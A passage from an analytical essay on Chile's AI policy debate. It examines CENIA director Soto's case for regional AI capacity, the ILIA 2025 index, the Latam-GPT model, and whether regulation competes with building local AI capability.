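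Hermosilla also endorsed two points made by Claudia López, another researcher with a post at CENIA. López saw evidence that some AI systems systematically harm more vulnerable groups, and she wanted the proposed AI commission to have proper resources and members from several disciplines. Both women stressed a harm that Soto has not mentioned in his statements, and they were much more specific than he has been about what a law should do. Their views show the range of opinion around CENIA but don't establish what Soto, its director, thought.

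### Why the disputes cooled

This consultation produced less open disagreement than one might expect. In *Cooling down AI regulation controversies*, Humeres, Cotoras and colleagues (2025) studied 51 sessions in the two chambers from 2023 and 2024. They found that socially and environmentally sensitive issues often dropped out of the discussion in favour of quick consensus, and describe three ways this happened.

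Speakers often presented AI as a finished, neutral tool, which took attention away from the people who design and deploy it. Legislators also favoured topics of immediate political concern, such as public safety, over longer-term ones like technological sovereignty and the environment. Some participants, mainly from industry, proposed ethical principles and self-regulation instead of binding rules.

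The first of these bears directly on Soto's column. His second premise is close to the neutral-tool view, but he also gave AI scientists the job of aligning their systems, so he didn't put all the responsibility on users. Durán's more recent comments fit that view better. In September 2026 he told La Tercera that AI carries no "risk in itself" and that the threat is irresponsible use by people (Ferraro, 2026, *Rodrigo Durán, gerente de Cenia*). But a biased hiring tool harms candidates even when an employer uses it responsibly, carefully following its instructions.

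Humeres and colleagues also criticise the choice of experts, saying that many technical experts had a second affiliation that brought in corporate interests, while people from outside computer science carried less weight. Soto has several affiliations himself, which is a reason to ask which role he is speaking in, but it doesn't show that he argued for Zippedi's interests.

The study is good evidence that these patterns occurred, since it covers so many sessions, but because it is qualitative, it is weaker evidence that they changed the text of the bill. López is one of its six authors and had her own views on the legislation, so it isn't entirely an outsider's account. Humeres and colleagues also found constructive exchanges in some sessions and recommend a better balance of disciplines and viewpoints. The cooling didn't last. By late 2026 the Kast government was openly attacking the risk-based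 approach, and who should answer for harm was again in dispute.

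## Soto's case for building AI capacity, and how it bears on regulation

Soto has said much more about what Latin America should build than about what it should restrict. In his 2025 interview with RedCLARA, he argued that the region's countries should develop AI together and share the results openly. He didn't mention Chile's AI bill, but its supporters and opponents both appeal to this goal.

### The argument

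Soto said that several Latin American countries have improved, but North America, Europe and Asia are moving so fast that the gap is widening. He also sees a lack of urgency, because some governments have written national AI strategies without the money to carry them out quickly.

Soto argued that Latin American countries have to work together because large language models need more computing power than any one of them can provide. He said their shared languages, history and problems should make this easier. He also argued that AI grew over the past two decades largely because anyone could use public datasets and free software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which researchers use to build neural networks. He concluded that openness and collaboration could be Latin America's own model of AI development.

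Soto wants AI to make everyone in the region happier and more prosperous, and isn't particularly concerned about whether the region becomes a global superpower. But a region can prosper from technology that others build, so he needs to explain why using foreign AI isn't enough. He told WIRED that the large models, however powerful, "cannot cover all aspects relevant to our reality" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*).

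### The United States, China and Europe

Soto told RedCLARA that he and Omar Florez, a Peruvian researcher who leads the pre-training of the regional language model Latam-GPT, had compared the strategies of other regions. In his account, the United States protects and rewards its big technology companies. China does much the same, but adds broad access to data and some open-source collaboration to catch up. Europe emphasises regulation and "AI factories", centres for supercomputing and experimentation.

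*Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026), the main report on CENIA's regional index, contains a fuller version. The chapter has no named author, but it probably draws on the same analysis. It describes the EU AI Act as an attempt to protect fundamental rights, and cites the French company Mistral as evidence that Europe can combine regulation with leading innovation. It presents the Act fairly favorably but doesn't recommend that Chile copy it.

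The chapter also shows that openness is less distinctive than Soto suggests. OpenAI and xAI released some open models in 2025, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release them as a strategy. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have open models too. Latin America would stand out by having many countries build one model together and publish the data and training code as well as the finished product.

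### What ILIA measures

CENIA produces the ILIA index with the UN's economic commission for the region (CEPAL in Spanish, ECLAC in English). The index scores 19 countries from 0 to 100 on more than 100 measures. Enabling factors, such as connectivity, data and trained people, make up 40% of the total. Research, development and adoption make up 35%, and governance 25%.

The volume of country profiles in *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) ranks Chile first, with 70.56 points against a regional average of 42.98. Chile led in enabling factors and in research, development and adoption, and its governance score of 83.24 was second to Brazil's. But it was below the regional average in high-performance computing and in the capacity of its GPUs, the chips that train AI models. Chile's leading AI centre recommends openness, but the country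 ranked only 14th for the productivity of its open-source developers and 12th for the quality of their work.

The governance score mostly measures whether institutions and documents exist. Half of it depends on a country's AI strategy and the bodies behind it, 20% on its participation in international agreements and standards, and 30% on regulation. The regulation part covers data protection, cybersecurity, ethics and sustainability as well as AI law. A country gets points for having an AI bill or law, whatever its content, so the Boric bill and the Kast government's replacement would earn the same score.

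The index can also give a high score to a strategy without funding. Colombia's strategy has a budget of about US$116 million, while Chile's specifies no total budget, yet Chile scores slightly higher for its strategy (88.89 against 87.04). Soto's complaint about unfunded strategies applies to Chile, which ranks first in his index.

Soto is listed first among the seven coordinators of ILIA 2025, four of whom work at CENIA. CENIA, a Chilean centre that wants more investment in AI, therefore helped produce a ranking that puts Chile first and recommends more investment. ECLAC's involvement and the published method make deliberate favouritism unlikely, but choosing the measures still involves judgement.

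### Is the gap widening?

ILIA alone isn't enough to answer this, because it compares Latin American countries only with each other and its method has changed between editions. Soto and Durán offer better evidence in their signed foreword to the English summary of the *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2025). The region has 6.6% of the world's GDP but only 1.12% of its investment in AI, which shows that the gap is large but not whether it is growing. Their evidence of a trend is that the region's shortfall in AI talent relative to the world average has widened faster since 2022.

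Research is further behind than investment. Soto and colleagues report that in 2024, only 68 of the 24,422 papers (0.28%) in the main programmes of 21 leading conferences had authors at Latin American or Caribbean institutions.

The region seems to be keeping up in its use of AI. ECLAC estimates that it accounts for 14% of the world's visits to AI tools but only 11% of its internet users. A third of Chile's mobile subscribers use generative AI apps. So Soto's premise is plausible for building AI but probably wrong for using it. Whether the gap in building AI matters depends on how much a country loses by using what others have built.

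His premise about strategies is better supported. Nine of the 19 countries have a national AI strategy, and Soto and colleagues say that only a few have budgets, implementation plans or ways to measure results. There are exceptions to the lack of urgency. Brazil and Costa Rica have increased their investment significantly, and public investment in data centres across the region reached almost US$200 million in 2025.

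### Does the region need to pool its computers?

Brazil has more than 90% of the region's high-performance computing, with over 121,000 teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second). Argentina is second with 8,582. Adding every other country's machines would increase Brazil's capacity by a ninth at most. Pooling would help Chile a great deal and Brazil very little, so Brazil would need some other reason to take part.

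Single countries can also build language models if they spend enough. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) cites Switzerland, which built its own, but says Latin America faces particular difficulties. In Chile, the University of Tarapacá has invested US$10 million in a supercomputing centre that, according to Tech Policy Press, can train large models domestically.

Soto's premise is therefore too strong for models of Latam-GPT's size. It is much more plausible for the most powerful models, but a region with 1.12% of global AI investment probably couldn't build those even if its countries pooled their resources. A better argument for collaboration is that it saves money and brings in data and expertise that no single country has.

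### What openness can and can't do

The historical premise is largely right. According to the ILIA chapter, technology companies began to publish their tools in the 2000s partly because talented young researchers didn't want to work in secret. The companies then found that outsiders improved the tools, which sped up their own work. In *Economic and Workforce Impacts of AI in Latin America*, Gerosa and Hermansen (2025) report that 38% of Latin American organisations use open-source AI, but the study was commissioned, and Hermansen works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source.

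But the fact that openness helped AI as a whole doesn't mean it will help Latin America catch up. Companies in richer countries can use anything the region publishes, and they have more computers to use it with. According to the chapter, AI grew because of data and computing power as well as openness, and the region is short of computing power and publicly available data. Openness does make it cheaper to take part, which may be enough for Soto, since he isn't trying to build an AI superpower.

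### Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT is the main test of Soto's argument. CENIA began the project in October 2023 and launched the model on 10 February 2026. It works mainly in Spanish and Portuguese, and Marca Chile (2026) reports that the team wants to add indigenous languages gradually. The public can't chat with it directly. Developers, companies and governments adapt it for their own purposes, so Soto compares it to an engine that others can build a car around.

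The model has about 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. More than 40 institutions in 12 countries had joined by the time Soto and colleagues described the project. Universities, libraries, ministries and others had contributed over 900 gigabytes of text, or about 200 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Web and other data brought the total to 4.5 trillion tokens, of which partners supplied only about 4%. But the training data is also reported as 200 billion tokens, so the partners' texts may have played a much larger part in training.

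Latam-GPT probably started from an existing foreign model, though the project's account doesn't name one. Its 200 billion training tokens come to only about three per parameter, far fewer than developers now normally use to train a model of this size from scratch.

The project also relied on foreign computing. The team trained the first version on Amazon's cloud, partly in the United States, with some work on smaller machines in Santiago. They planned to use the Tarapacá centre for later versions. The project had cost nearly US$3 million before launch. Most of the money came from CENIA's own resources, which are partly public, and the rest came from CAF, a regional development bank, and other contributors.

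CENIA has been developing a test to see whether Latam-GPT answers questions about the region better than its rivals do. The researchers choose reliable texts about subjects such as food, literature and festivals, then write questions that those texts answer, so the answers are easy to check. A question might ask for the name of the Mapuche people's language, for example. But if the texts are also in Latam-GPT's training data, a good score could reflect memorization of those particular documents. The test would be more convincing if it used texts that neither Latam-GPT nor its rivals had been trained on, and if it included practical tasks as well as factual questions.

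Before the model's launch, CENIA and two government bodies had identified 15 public-sector projects that drew on it directly or indirectly, on problems such as municipal paperwork and public purchasing. The timing makes this better evidence of official interest than of demand for the finished model.

### Is a regional model worth building?

The research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that prices for capable models were falling fast, so a Chilean municipality might do better to rent a leading foreign model and give it the local documents it needs.

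Soto would presumably reply that a low price doesn't fill the gaps in a model's knowledge. At the launch he said that foreign models do contain Latin American data, but only in "a fairly small proportion" (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). According to the same article, ChatGPT depicts a typical Chilean man in a poncho in front of the Andes. That image is a stereotype, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT would handle a Chilean building permit badly. Supplying the model with local documents could also fill many of those gaps.

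Latam-GPT may also trail the leading models in general ability. Its team was aiming for 300 billion tokens of training text, an amount it compared with that of GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Soto responds that the model should specialise, and when someone asks about Latin America, he wants it to reply that this is its speciality. That works for questions about regional literature but less well for municipal paperwork, where a model needs to follow complicated instructions as well as have local knowledge.

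Adapting an existing model might be cheaper. La Nación's *Una inteligencia artificial que hable nuestro idioma* (2025), an opinion piece, recommends techniques such as LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, leaves the original model unchanged and takes a fraction of the computing power. But the region would still depend on foreign developers for the underlying abilities, the licence and any better version. If Latam-GPT started from a foreign model, it shares this problem. The dependence is milder than with a rented model, because the team keeps a copy that nobody can switch off or reprice.

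The best defence of Latam-GPT is that the project has produced a collection of regional texts, a way of testing local knowledge, and people who know how to train a large model, all of which will stay useful after the model is out of date. Soto made a similar point when he said that the aim was not just to reach Ithaca but to build something along the way. I find this fairly persuasive at a cost of US$3 million, but the same argument would justify almost any research project. The project should be judged against the doctoral scholarships or shared GPUs that the same money could have funded.

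### Do rules and capacity compete?

People who say that regulation helps or hurts a country's AI industry often run together claims that need different evidence.

Rules cost small developers money. Suppose a five-person start-up in Santiago builds a hiring tool on Latam-GPT and competes with a large foreign vendor. Under the 2024 bill, both would probably have to meet the high-risk duties, such as documentation, but only the vendor could spread the cost over thousands of customers. The bill's sandboxes and lighter duties for small firms would reduce the problem but not remove it. An open model would also help, because the start-up could look up at least the data that the Latam-GPT team added.

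Soto's words give this claim some support. In their foreword, he and Durán complain that the region often prioritises "regulatory debates that may hinder the development of technology" that serves people. This is more critical of regulation than anything in his interviews. But they write "may", name no country or bill, and don't mention costs or small firms. They also ask for better measures of safety, traceability and explainability, so they aren't dismissing the concerns behind the rules.

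Rules also need local experts to enforce them. A regulator has to understand a hiring tool well enough to tell whether its developer tested it properly. In 2024, Chile had only 205 researchers who had published on AI in each of the last three years, and universities, companies and the data agency would all want to hire from this group or from its students. The region has already had this problem with cybersecurity, where Soto and colleagues found that most countries had reasonable laws but lacked the trained staff and institutions to deal with attacks.

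This means that regulators compete with industry for the same people in the short run, though training more of them helps both in the long run. Soto's calls for more talent fit this claim, but he has presented talent as a way to build AI and hasn't linked it to enforcement.

The evidence for the third claim, that clear rules build trust and adoption, is mixed. Chile has no AI law but ranks first in the region for generative AI use, so consumers don't seem to be waiting for a law. Hospitals and banks might be more cautious, because they have more to lose.

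There is better evidence that legal certainty helps people who build AI. Patricia Díaz, a lawyer who advises Latam-GPT on data rights, named legal uncertainty as one of the project's main challenges, since copyright laws in most of the region have few exceptions for training. The 2024 bill's copyright exception would have helped, so on this point a more detailed law could help local developers more than a looser one.

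Soto hasn't made the claim about trust in his own name. The unsigned ILIA chapter comes closest. It recommends that governments provide clear regulatory frameworks and long-term funding, along with common regional standards and sandboxes. If the chapter reflects his views, he wants some regulation that makes experiments easier and doesn't vary much between countries, but it's unclear how strict he thinks it should be.

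### The same goal, opposite conclusions

Boric's government treated building AI capacity and regulating AI as compatible. At the Latam-GPT launch, 21 months after sending the AI bill to Congress, Boric said the project made the region "an active and sovereign player in the economy of the future", according to Marca Chile. His science minister, Aldo Valle, said Latin America could not simply be a passive user of AI.

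Ximena Lincolao, Kast's science minister, made almost the same point that August when she said Chile has to create with AI and not just consume it. But her government then filed the looser substitute amendment.

The two governments can agree on the goal and disagree about the law because the goal doesn't settle how burdensome rules are or what they achieve. Lincolao's argument depends on the claim that the 2024 bill would discourage a significant number of Chilean developers. This is possible, but Chile has never had an AI law, so one can't be the main reason for its shortage of GPUs or for research spending of only 0.36% of GDP. Looser rules would also help foreign vendors sell to Chilean employers, which would increase Chile's consumption of AI as well as its creation.

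Boric's position depends on the bill's duties being affordable to comply with, or on their building enough trust to make up for their cost. Latam-GPT doesn't show either, because its developers built it before any of those duties applied.

Soto's argument is compatible with either position. He asks most clearly for money, computing power and cooperation between countries, and a law about risk provides little of these, whether it is strict or loose. The proposed tax benefit for technology firms would have come closer to providing them, but it would have rewarded companies for investing in Chile even if they shared nothing with the rest of the region.
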